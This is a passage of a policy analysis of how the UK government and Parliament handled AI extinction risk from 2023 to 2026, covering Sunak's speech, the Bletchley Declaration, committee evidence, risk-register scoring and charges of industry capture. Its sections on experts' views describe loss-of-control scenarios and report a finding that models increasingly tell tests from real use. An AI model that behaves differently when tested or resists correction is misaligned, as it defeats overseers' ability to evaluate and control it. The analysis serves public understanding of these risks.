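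The Government Office for Science also warned that many people who predicted imminent general intelligence had a commercial interest in it, and that the need to attract investors was "highly likely to influence" what industry figures said in public and in private. That warning applies to the company heads Sunak had met in May, but it gives no reason to discount Hinton or Bengio.

Both papers carry disclaimers that they are not government policy. The discussion paper's outside reviewers, who included both Bengio and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic, did not endorse its contents. The discussion paper ends with a call for more research and international cooperation. The Government Office for Science went further by listing measures that could reduce the risk, including "requiring reporting of training of large-scale models" and safety assessments, but it did not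 recommend that ministers adopt them.

### Sunak's speech of 26 October

The next day Sunak gave the speech that put extinction on the front pages (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He listed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse before raising the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI completely, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He then quoted the extinction statement in full, but immediately added that people need not lose sleep over the risk "right now" and that some experts think it will never happen.

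Sunak attributed the claim that AI could cause extinction to leading experts, many of whom built the technology, and argued that leaders had a responsibility to take it seriously. He did not say that extinction was likely, or that he believed AI could cause it. A few minutes later he said, "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate."

His reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. Losing control of AI is unlikely, but the consequences would be so serious that governments must act.
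2. Only the companies test their models for safety at present, and they should not mark their own homework.
3. Britain presumes in favour of innovation, and nobody can write sensible laws for a technology that they do not yet fully understand.
4. Therefore the government should first learn to test the models itself, and should not hurry to legislate.

He announced a state testing body, the AI Safety Institute, to carry this out. He also proposed an international expert panel, modelled on the one that assesses climate change, to report on the science, and argued that a country known for safe AI would attract jobs and investment. The Institute for Government (2023) attributed the contrast between Britain's activity abroad and its light touch at home to the government's enthusiasm for the opportunities AI offered.

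It can be consistent to cite extinction and decline to regulate. If a danger is some way off and poorly understood, it can make sense to fund research before writing rules, because badly written rules might miss the danger and do damage elsewhere. On this reading, Sunak took the risk seriously enough to spend £100 million on a taskforce and devote a summit to it, but not enough to pass a law he might have to rewrite in a year.

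The weak point is the third premise, the claim of ignorance. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called this claim "overly bleak" because researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its social and ethical risks. That is a good reply on discrimination and unfair decisions, but it is less persuasive on loss of control, because the government's scientists had just reported that no agreed measures existed for the most worrying capabilities.

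But ignorance about AI justifies much less than Sunak wanted it to. It is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules about how a model must work, but not to let companies decide whether anyone else may inspect it. Regulators require trials for medicines whose workings scientists only partly understand, in large part because of those gaps in understanding. The government could have required companies to report large training runs, or to let a state body test models before release, while knowing little about what went on inside them. The white paper had already raised the idea of reporting large training runs, and the Government Office for Science had listed it again the day before the speech.

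Four days later, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the American government, whose officials understood the technology no better than Sunak's did. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2025. Sunak could have asked Parliament for a similar requirement without rushing into a general AI law.

Sunak's second premise, that companies should not mark their own homework, makes the omission harder to defend, because companies could still choose whether to give the government access to their models. The taskforce did have access, and Sunak was proud that companies had "trusted the UK" with it, but they could withdraw it. He could reasonably have argued that a small country gets more from goodwill than from compulsion. In the speech, he instead argued from ignorance about the technology and the importance of innovation.

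Sunak also did not say how long the government would wait before regulating. Asked about regulation afterwards, he repeated that encouraging innovation had "historically" been the right approach and that it was hard to regulate what one did not fully understand, according to City A.M.'s *Rishi Sunak*. Frontier models change every few months, so a government that waits for full understanding may never legislate. Even the CBI (2023), a business lobby that welcomed the promise not to rush, wanted the summit balanced by support for "immediate effective governance" of AI already in use.

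### What the governments agreed at Bletchley Park

On 1 November, the first day of the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined a year later. Its central warning is of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The governments were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

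The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the text. Some press coverage overstated what the countries had agreed. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported them as agreeing that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The text is narrower, because harm can be catastrophic without threatening humanity as a whole. Its wording is loose enough that a government that fears extinction and one that thinks the idea absurd could both sign it.

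The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies "across our countries", while recognising that national approaches might differ. They said that developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for dealing with harmful capabilities. The text does not bind companies, limit what anyone may train or set a level of danger at which development must stop. The signatories also said that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, wording close to the title of the British white paper.

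The UK government (2023) called the Bletchley Declaration a "world-first agreement". This was fair as a description of the diplomacy, since the United States and China had both signed the same account of frontier risks, but the declaration did not commit either country to do much about them.

The next day, a smaller group made up of ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed a plan for governments to help test new models before release. China, whose presence had caused the most argument, signed the general warning but is not among the participants listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

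Participants discussed stricter measures in the sessions, but these did not become commitments. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants thought voluntary promises would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that governments should in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, which reverses Sunak's presumption in favour of innovation. Another proposal was for governments to test models during training. Participants left these ideas for later summits in South Korea and France. They also disagreed about which risks should come first, and some argued that the effects of AI on democracy, human rights and equality were just as urgent.

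The table puts the main documents of 2023 side by side.

| Date | Document | Harm named | Likelihood given | Action proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Pause letter | Serious threats to society and humanity | None | A six-month pause, by government order if necessary |
| 24 May | Joint statement by Sunak and company heads | Disinformation, national security, "existential threats" | None | Voluntary measures and work with the taskforce |
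| 30 May | Extinction statement | Extinction | None | A "global priority", with no measures named |
| 25 October | Government discussion paper | Misuse, harm to society, permanent loss of control | Disputed; very low according to many experts | More research and international cooperation |
| 25 October | Government Office for Science paper | An existential threat, among other risks | Impossible to rule out; highly unlikely according to many experts | A list of possible measures, none recommended |
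| 26 October | Sunak's speech | Weapons, crime, loss of control, extinction | "Most unlikely" for loss of control | A testing institute and a summit, but no rush to regulate |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | A "potential" only | Shared research, with each country choosing its own policy |

Warnings of greater harm did not always come with proposals for stronger action. The pause letter made a less specific claim than extinction but called for the most drastic measure. The extinction statement proposed no measure, which probably made it easier for a Prime Minister to quote. British officials first addressed the likelihood of loss of control in October, and whenever they did so, they stressed that many experts considered it improbable. When Sunak needed agreement from nearly thirty governments, the word "extinction" was dropped.

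### What Sunak and Hogarth have said since

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, traces the testing institute to the Downing Street meeting of May 2023. Sunak recalled the three company heads telling him that AI was improving faster and faster and would deeply affect jobs, national security and the work of government. He said that even they had not expected such quick progress.

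His account is plausible, but parts of the government were already working on advanced AI before the meeting with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. The Government Office for Science had started consulting experts in April, and the £100 million taskforce already existed on the day of the meeting, since the company heads promised that afternoon to work with it. The meeting more likely persuaded the Prime Minister to take personal charge than gave the government the idea.

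In the newspaper's account, he recalls discussing jobs and national security, but he also leaves out "existential threats", the most striking phrase in the joint statement. He may have forgotten it after three years, or mentioned the worries that sound most sensible in 2026. Extinction may also have been a smaller part of the conversation than the statement suggests.

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest when the company was worth a small fraction of its 2026 value. He called the decision "expensive" but said that the government had a role in getting the technology right. The sale removed his financial interest in one of the companies the institute would test. His move from funding frontier AI to examining it for the government also shows how small the circle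 of people involved was.

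## How much weight extinction arguments deserve, and what experts told Parliament

Rishi Sunak told the public in October 2023 that some experts feared AI could cause human extinction, and also that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. A minister with a budget to set cannot do much with either remark. Getting from "AI could kill everyone" to a policy takes several more claims, and people who disagree about the policy may disagree about only one of them. In full, the argument runs like this:

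1. Advanced AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control.
2. The chance of this is not negligible.
3. The stakes are high enough to justify acting before anyone has proof.
4. Government can lower the chance.
5. The cost to other aims, such as economic growth, is acceptable.
6. Therefore government should act now to reduce the risk.

Two parliamentary committees heard evidence on these claims. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had questioned 24 people by the time it published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses for *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), which mainly covers the next three years.

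### Whether it could happen, and how likely it is

The Lords described a scenario in which governments and companies build highly intelligent AI into important systems to gain a political, economic or military advantage. People then lose control, either because they gradually hand over decisions or because a machine has harmful goals, the two routes in the government's discussion paper of October 2023. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, and the Cambridge researcher Richard Moulange gave MPs more concrete examples of security threats, including new biological weapons, unintended military escalation and weaker nuclear deterrence, none of which requires a machine that is conscious or wishes anyone harm.

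Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute replied that the abilities of current models were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require. A chatbot that can describe a pathogen is no use to a terrorist without materials and, probably, a sophisticated laboratory. Even then, a disaster that kills thousands falls far short of human extinction. Much of the evidence witnesses offered for extinction supported only the smaller disaster.

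MPs made a weaker objection of their own, writing that people should not see AI as something that "creates sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". A program does not have to be sentient to write better AI software or to make a decision without asking anyone. The MPs combined sentience, which few worried researchers warn about, with self-improvement and independent decisions, which many of them do warn about.

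Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the most useful testimony on likelihood. He told the Lords that language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". They could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, which he thought a system would need in order to overcome human resistance. He could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than 20 years to fix this. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at Cohere, which sells language models, saw no strong existential risk from them.

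These two witnesses could both be right, because Blunsom was talking about language models and Russell was talking about what researchers might build with them. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, held both views. He told MPs in January 2023 that AI was still very far from human-level intelligence, and also that the predictions of catastrophe could come true.

The Lords found surveys in which people in the industry gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, while others thought it unlikely and no cause for concern. The 10% covers only the arrival of human-level AI, and several more things would have to go wrong before anyone died. Suppose there are three: the system has harmful goals, nobody notices in time, and it then defeats every attempt to stop it. If each has an even chance once the previous one has happened, the overall chance is 1 in 80. If each has a 1 in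 10 chance, it is 1 in 10,000. Neither set of guesses is absurd, and we can't yet tell by experiment which is closer.

### Acting before there is proof

Peers debated the Lords report on 21 November 2024. In Hansard's record of the debate, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, Lord Strasburger argues that even a very low probability of catastrophe would not excuse inaction, because the catastrophe would be irreversible. He quotes the astronomer Lord Rees, who had compared protection against global catastrophes to fire insurance, which householders buy even though they don't expect their house to burn down.

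The comparison is valid but limited. With most dangers, a government can wait for the first accidents and then legislate. The Lords committee noted that Britain did not make drivers wear seatbelts until 1983, nearly a century after their invention. Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so a government that insists on proof before acting would in practice never act.

But insurers set premiums knowing roughly how many houses burn down each year, and nobody has a similar record for AI. And if a large enough disaster justifies action however small its probability, then anyone who can imagine a worse disaster can claim the budget. A defensible version of the insurance argument should require a plausible mechanism and some evidence that the steps in it are starting to happen.

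Russell put the burden of proof on developers. He pointed out that the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that companies building language models could not do so. On this view, their ignorance is a reason for caution. Requiring such proof is fair for a company that wants to connect its model to the electricity grid, but harder to apply to one that is only training a model, because nobody knows what an adequate demonstration of safety would look like.

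For Britain, the weakest part of the argument is the claim that government can lower the chance of extinction. Osborne suggested the international controls on nuclear weapons as a template. His fellow researcher Michael Cohen asked MPs to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone. If all countries understood what the button did, he said, none would race to reach it. His example assumes that governments agree about the danger, and they do not. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee acknowledged that reaching a shared understanding, with inspections like those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, would be a serious diplomatic and technical challenge. Without such an agreement, Britain has little power over the models that companies train abroad.

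Whether the expense and delay are acceptable depends on what ministers do. The Lords cited the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of a motor vehicle with a flag, as a law that came too early. A research team costs little and delays no useful product, whereas a halt to AI development could delay new medicines and other products. The conclusion "government should act now" is compatible with either, so a minister who accepts all five premises must still decide which action to take.

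### The Commons committee: last of twelve challenges

In August 2023 MPs listed twelve challenges of governing AI, starting with bias and privacy and ending with "The Existential challenge". They said some people thought AI was a major threat to human life, and that if this was possible, governance needed to protect national security. National security is a narrower concern, because it covers an enemy with a new weapon but not obviously a society that has slowly handed its decisions to machines.

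The committee quoted two men with government roles to represent the worried side. Ian Hogarth, then chair of the government's AI taskforce, had written in the press that "God-like AI" could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's advisers, had said in June 2023 that models might within two years be able to "kill many humans, not all humans". Clifford's warning was about mass casualties, so it is more relevant to arguments about biological or cyber attacks than to arguments about extinction.

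The committee contrasted these views with that of Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, who said that a focus on artificial general intelligence crowded out rational discussion of other outcomes. It also quoted Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at MIT Technology Review, who suggested that if something sounded like bad science fiction, maybe it was. Neither remark gives a reason to think that loss of control is improbable, since Pineau's is about how people spend their attention and Heaven's is about tone.

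MPs did not choose between the two sides or estimate a probability. They asked the government to address all twelve challenges and called for a tightly focused AI bill in the next King's Speech. Their main reason was that the EU and the United States would otherwise set the standards Britain had to follow, so someone who dismissed extinction risk could still have supported the bill. CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, an account of Whittlestone's evidence, came closer to arguing from the extreme risks themselves. It recommended that the government consider cross-sector regulation that anticipated such risks, since regulators working sector by sector might miss them.

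The King's Speech of 7 November 2023 contained no AI bill. The UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the inquiry's publications page, lists the government's formal reply to the committee under 16 November. The committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, after Sunak had called a general election, and addressed it to the next government. The MPs still supported regulation by sector, but they also asked for a regular check on whether it was time to legislate, which the 2023 white paper had lacked. Under the recommendation, quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, ministers would report to Parliament every quarter on their criteria for legislating and whether those criteria had been met. This is a sensible request when the danger is uncertain, because it makes ministers say in advance what would change their minds.

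### The Lords committee: compulsory tests, but not for fear of extinction

In its summary, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities. It thought the government had moved too far towards a narrow view of AI safety and should pay more attention to commercial opportunities and near-term harm.

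The body of the report is more cautious. Peers found a "non-zero likelihood" of existential risk, but considered it almost certain that this risk would not materialise within three years and highly likely that it would not within ten. They said the government still had a duty to monitor all eventualities. They also hoped that concern would decline as understanding grew and developers became more responsible.

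Strasburger complained that the committee had given the subject seven of its 259 paragraphs. A short discussion can still be right, so a better complaint is that peers designed an inquiry into language models looking three years ahead, then used it to reach a conclusion about all AI over ten years. Russell had told them that the danger lay in combining language models with abilities that other research might supply, which an inquiry with this scope was badly placed to assess.

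The committee took a lesser danger far more seriously. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that might involve over 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or £10 billion of damage, and thought this unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out. It described three routes:

- A model could help someone make and release a biological or chemical agent. Researchers had already shown that language models could identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers who were unlikely to raise the alarm.
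- Future models could become much better at cyberattacks and act partly on their own, though research suggested that such systems did not yet exist.
- A model connected to water, power or military systems could fail suddenly, and engineers might struggle to repair something whose workings they could not follow.

John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, compared AI with aviation. Engineers design aircraft software so that they can find faults quickly, and they traced the fault behind Britain's 2014 air traffic control failure within 45 minutes. He did not think anyone could yet analyse a language model in this way. Evidence from Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, should have worried ministers more than any forecast. She confirmed that there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic AI risk, although those for pandemics were well understood.

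Peers called this an "intelligence blind spot". They asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an account of how a catastrophe might happen and which signs would precede it. They wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, and called it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. The committee thought fear of extinction was exaggerated, yet it asked for stronger powers over developers than Sunak was willing to seek, even though he had quoted the extinction statement in a speech.

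Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the Lords committee that the AI Safety Institute was doing "foundational" research. Peers wrote to ask what the government was doing about nearer-term security threats. It listed its programmes but declined to say whether it was expanding them. Four days after the Lords report came out, the government put off legislation in its response to the white paper consultation.

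### The experts in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) is the closest thing to an agreed scientific account. It grew out of the Bletchley Park summit, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. Bengio signed both public warnings of 2023, so he is not neutral, but the contributors hold a wide range of views.

Bengio and his colleagues judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities to bring about a loss of control, but that they were improving in relevant ways, including working for longer without supervision. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. Some thought it implausible, while others thought it likely enough, or bad enough, to deserve serious attention now.

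One finding was that models had more often begun to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. This weakens the claim that a testing institute can lower the risk, at least with current tests. It also gives some support to those worried about extinction, because the fear in 2023 was of systems that resist correction, and behaving differently during a test would be one part of that. However, a model that recognises a test does not necessarily have a plan, and the finding could have a simpler explanation, such as test questions that look artificial.

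Experts therefore still disagree after three years of rapid progress. More evidence has made the individual steps easier to discuss, but there is no probability that most specialists accept. Ministers knew this nine months before AISI's warning of November 2026.

### What the National Risk Register can and cannot score

The UK government compares disasters in its *National Risk Register* (2025), the public version of a classified assessment. It covers risks from floods to attacks on NATO allies. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely variations, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The register sets out the scales, and the table gives two of the measures of impact.

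| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in five years, or in two years for deliberate attacks, where the threat changes faster. Officials estimate the chance of an attack by weighing the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. For impact, they score seven kinds of harm, including damage to essential services and the environment, and combine the scores into one.

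This works well for a pandemic. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. Officials can count earlier pandemics and consult hospital records, and experts from outside government can challenge the result.

The scales cannot distinguish extinction from much smaller disasters. An event that killed 1,001 people would score 5 for deaths, and so would one that killed the whole population of about 69 million. A chance of 1 in 600 over five years gets the same likelihood score as a chance of 1 in a billion. The case for worrying about extinction depends on telling a terrible event from one that nobody survives, and a small probability from a minute one. An extinction scenario would probably be removed before anyone scored it, because the practice is to set aside unlikely extremes.

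The method also treats accidents and attacks differently, which makes some AI risks hard to classify. If an AI system evaded human control because of goals its developers never intended, no person would have meant harm, but the system might still work around defences as an attacker does. Officials would have to decide whether to assess this risk over two years or five, and whether "intent" means anything in such a case. They would have no track record to check their choices against.

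None of the 89 risks in the 2025 register was a loss of control over AI. The UK government classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life, and assessed chronic risks separately. Its examples of possible harms from AI were disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. The 2026 edition lists 95 risks and linked scenarios, and its guide still classes AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antibiotic resistance. The new entries include a failure of digital systems that draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. Officials also say they are monitoring how AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier.

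The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, explains that chronic risks are too persistent and too bound up with other systems for ordinary probability scoring to work well, so it uses workshops and imagined futures instead. This is reasonable for a gradual loss of control over AI, but a sudden one would be an emergency, which the risk register is meant to cover.

In the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament from February, the minister Dan Jarvis was asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. He said that all risks were under review and that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. He also pointed to a separate AI risk register at the technology department, which does cover loss of control. So the government has not ignored the possibility, but the public cannot compare it with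 floods or pandemics on a common scale. "Chronic risk" is a category, not an official finding that extinction is improbable.

The 2025 register also includes the scale that British intelligence analysts use to turn words into percentages. "Almost certain" means 95–100%, "highly likely" means 80–90%, and a "remote chance" means 0–5%. The Lords committee used all three phrases. If it meant them in this sense, "highly likely not within the next decade" leaves a 10–20% chance of an existential disaster by early 2034. That would be surprisingly high for a committee that thought the worry exaggerated, and it contradicts the "remote chance" in the same paragraph. The committee was probably using ordinary English, but a minister who wanted a figure from the report could equally justify 1% or 15%.

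### An illustrative sum

Putting figures into the argument shows how much the missing probability matters. British officials value preventing one death at roughly £2 million when they decide whether a safety measure, such as a better road junction, is worth its price. The figure reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. At that value, the deaths of all 69 million people in the UK would amount to a loss of £138 trillion, or about 46 years of national output at £3 trillion a year.

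The expected loss is that figure multiplied by the probability. The last column is for a policy that removes one hundredth of the existing risk.

| Chance of extinction in ten years | Expected UK deaths | Expected loss | Value of removing 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6.9 million | £13.8 trillion | £138 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 690,000 | £1.38 trillion | £13.8 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | £13.8 billion | £138 million |
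| 1 in 1 million | 69 | £138 million | £1.38 million |
| 1 in 100 million | Fewer than 1 | £1.38 million | £13,800 |

AISI costs around £60 million a year, or £600 million over the decade. Removing 1% of the extinction risk would be worth far more than that if the risk is 1 in 100, but less than a quarter of it if the risk is 1 in 10,000. Serious people's estimates of the risk fall on both sides of the break-even point. The 1% reduction is also a guess, and if the true figure is 0.1%, every amount in the last column falls to a tenth of what is shown.

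The sum also excludes deaths abroad and future generations, and it counts no loss if people survive under permanent machine control. These omissions all make the risk look smaller than it should. On the other hand, officials derived the value it uses from small risks on the roads, and that value may mean very little when multiplied by an entire country's population.

It is more helpful for ministers to ask how far a measure would have to lower the chance of extinction to justify its cost than to ask how likely extinction is. Ten years of AISI would have to lower that chance by about 1 in 230,000. A measure that cost Britain 1% of its national output for one year, or £30 billion, would have to lower it by about 1 in 4,600. If the whole risk is 1 in 10,000, the second measure could not be worth its cost even if it eliminated the risk.

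A testing institute does not really need the extinction argument to justify it, because the same work helps against biological weapons and cyberattacks, which worry almost everyone. The same goes for asking developers to report large training runs and for developing the warning indicators that McLean said did not exist. These measures are worth having across most of the range of extinction probabilities, and they would narrow that range. The same is true of MPs' proposal for quarterly reports on the criteria for legislation.

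Expensive measures are justified only if extinction is fairly probable and there is some confidence that British action would change the outcome. The second condition is often harder to meet. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10 should want a great deal done about it, but the risk might hardly change if Britain alone halted development while American and Chinese companies carried on. For that person, the argument supports spending heavily on international agreement and much less on restrictions that apply only in Britain.

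## Whether attention to extinction displaced present harms or served industry

Someone can accept that AI might cause human extinction and that AISI is worth its budget, and still think ministers spent too much of 2023 talking about extinction. Critics said that this talk drew attention away from people AI was already harming, that AI companies had steered the government, and that warnings of extinction were good advertising for those companies. Critics often made these complaints together, but each needs different evidence.

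### What the critics would have to show

Extinction risk distracted from present harms if it took up concern, time or money that would otherwise have gone to problems such as biased hiring software. Evidence that the government neglected those problems does not prove this, because it might have neglected them anyway.

Capture means that companies shape public policy to their advantage. A critic who alleges it has to identify what the companies wanted and show that they caused policy to move towards it. A friendly meeting in Downing Street is weak evidence of capture if the Prime Minister then does what he had already planned.

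Critics who call the warnings hype argue that frightening claims make a product look powerful, which helps its maker raise money and find customers. Some add that executives make the claims for that reason. Either way, the danger could still be real, just as missiles are still deadly when an arms dealer boasts about them to make a sale.

Some of these charges conflict. The editors of Nature argued in 2023 that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which encourages investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, feared instead that frightened governments would regulate so heavily that only a few companies survived. A company could conceivably get loose rules for itself and strict ones for its rivals, but a critic who alleges this should be able to identify those rules.

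### Complaints around the Bletchley Park summit

Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) announced the best-known British complaint, an open letter to Rishi Sunak, on 30 October, two days before the summit. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed it, including trade unions, Amnesty International, Liberty and Mozilla. In the full text, published by the TUC (the federation of British trade unions), they described people losing their jobs because of an algorithm's decision, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and police using discredited software to predict crime. They called the summit a "closed door event", too focused on speculation about systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

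That sentence combines the criticism that attention to extinction distracts from present harms with the criticism that it serves industry. But the signatories did not claim that extinction was impossible, and they argued that dealing with present harms would provide the basis for managing future ones. They mainly asked for an equal part in the discussions.

Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the summit for Sunak, blamed the small venue for the limit on numbers, according to Verdict. He gave a fuller answer on 8 November, when he and Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, appeared before the Commons science committee. In the UK Parliament transcript, Mian says that the split between civil society groups worried about the present and companies worried about extinction was "massively oversold". Clifford told MPs that bias was a safety issue and that the summit had discussed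 it. Government researchers had shown delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice to users whose questions suggested they were working class.

The demonstration about working-class users is fair evidence against the claim that the summit ignored bias. It does little to address the complaint by Kate Bell of the TUC that unions lacked proper representation, because delegates could watch it without hearing from anyone who represents those users.

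Vice President Kamala Harris made the distraction argument more diplomatically in a speech at the American embassy in London, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons demanded global action. She then described an older man losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were not existential for the people suffering them. She wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

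Harris's question works because "existential" has an everyday meaning as well as a technical one. A wrongful conviction can ruin a life, but preventing it takes different measures from preventing extinction. Harris could have made her point without the wordplay by citing the Biden administration's policies. That week the administration had required developers to report safety tests, announced its own testing institute, and ordered work on AI errors in hospitals.

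Harris also had national interests in mind. A White House official told The National (2023) that her speech was meant to "re-assert US global leadership on AI", a role that Sunak wanted for Britain. Sunak called the speech "incredibly significant" when they met in Downing Street that day (Harris 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting*). He defended the summit's focus on the same grounds as in his October speech. Computer Weekly quoted his boast that the £100 million for the taskforce was more than any other country had spent on AI safety.

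People in the industry disagreed among themselves. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the language model company Cohere, called debates about extinction an "absurd use of our time and the public's mind space", as Mollman (2023) reported in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd use'*. LeCun accused Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. He feared that the rules they wanted would wipe out open models, which anyone can download and adapt.

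Hassabis replied that he disagreed with most of this and was not seeking regulatory capture, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He listed misinformation, bias, misuse and the control of future systems as risks that needed attention, and said it was better to discuss rules before dangerous systems arrived. Both Hassabis and his accuser, Meta's AI chief, had company interests to protect. Meta was one of the largest publishers of open models, and strict rules on them would have hurt it.

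### Advisers, companies and donors

Critics also objected to the people advising the government. The Citizens (2023), a journalistic non-profit, investigated the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI, and found financial ties between its advisers and both AI companies and effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and some of its main donors fund research on AI and extinction.

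Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) published the main findings:

- Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Entrepreneur First, the company Clifford co-founded. Clifford was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board.
- Google had given about $10 million since 2016 to Mila, the institute of Yoshua Bengio, another board member.
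- David Krueger, a researcher on the taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. The article does not say how much of this was for research costs.
- Paul Christiano, another adviser, had worked for OpenAI until 2021. He was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

The department did not respond to questions about how it handled conflicts of interest or whether Christiano still had a financial stake in OpenAI. The taskforce's first progress report said only that appointments would follow the department's normal policy. In the same report, the government defended the board's range, which included Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

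Ministers should have published these interests before a journalist asked. Clifford was open about one of them in his evidence to MPs. Asked why he was not joining the new institute, he said he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". TIME describes him as on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI companies. These relationships were useful to a government that had no established way of talking to those executives, but they also worried the critics.

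But the list combines company funding with donations from people who fear extinction. A company might pay for influence in order to sell more AI, while those donors would presumably want companies to sell less of it, or at least sell it later. Bengio's case shows that a funding link can be weak evidence of whose interests someone serves. Despite his link to Google, he signed the pause letter of March 2023, which ran against the company's commercial interests. Some charitable money was also pledged to address present harms. Harris announced in London that ten philanthropies had committed $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

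### What survey experiments found about public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, directly tested the claim that attention to existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK, and the third 4,800 Americans.

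Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants five news headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not distort the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

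The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. The rise in the third was smaller and could have been due to chance. If existential risk distracted people from immediate harms, as critics say, worry about those harms should have fallen. On average, people thought the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones, whatever they had read.

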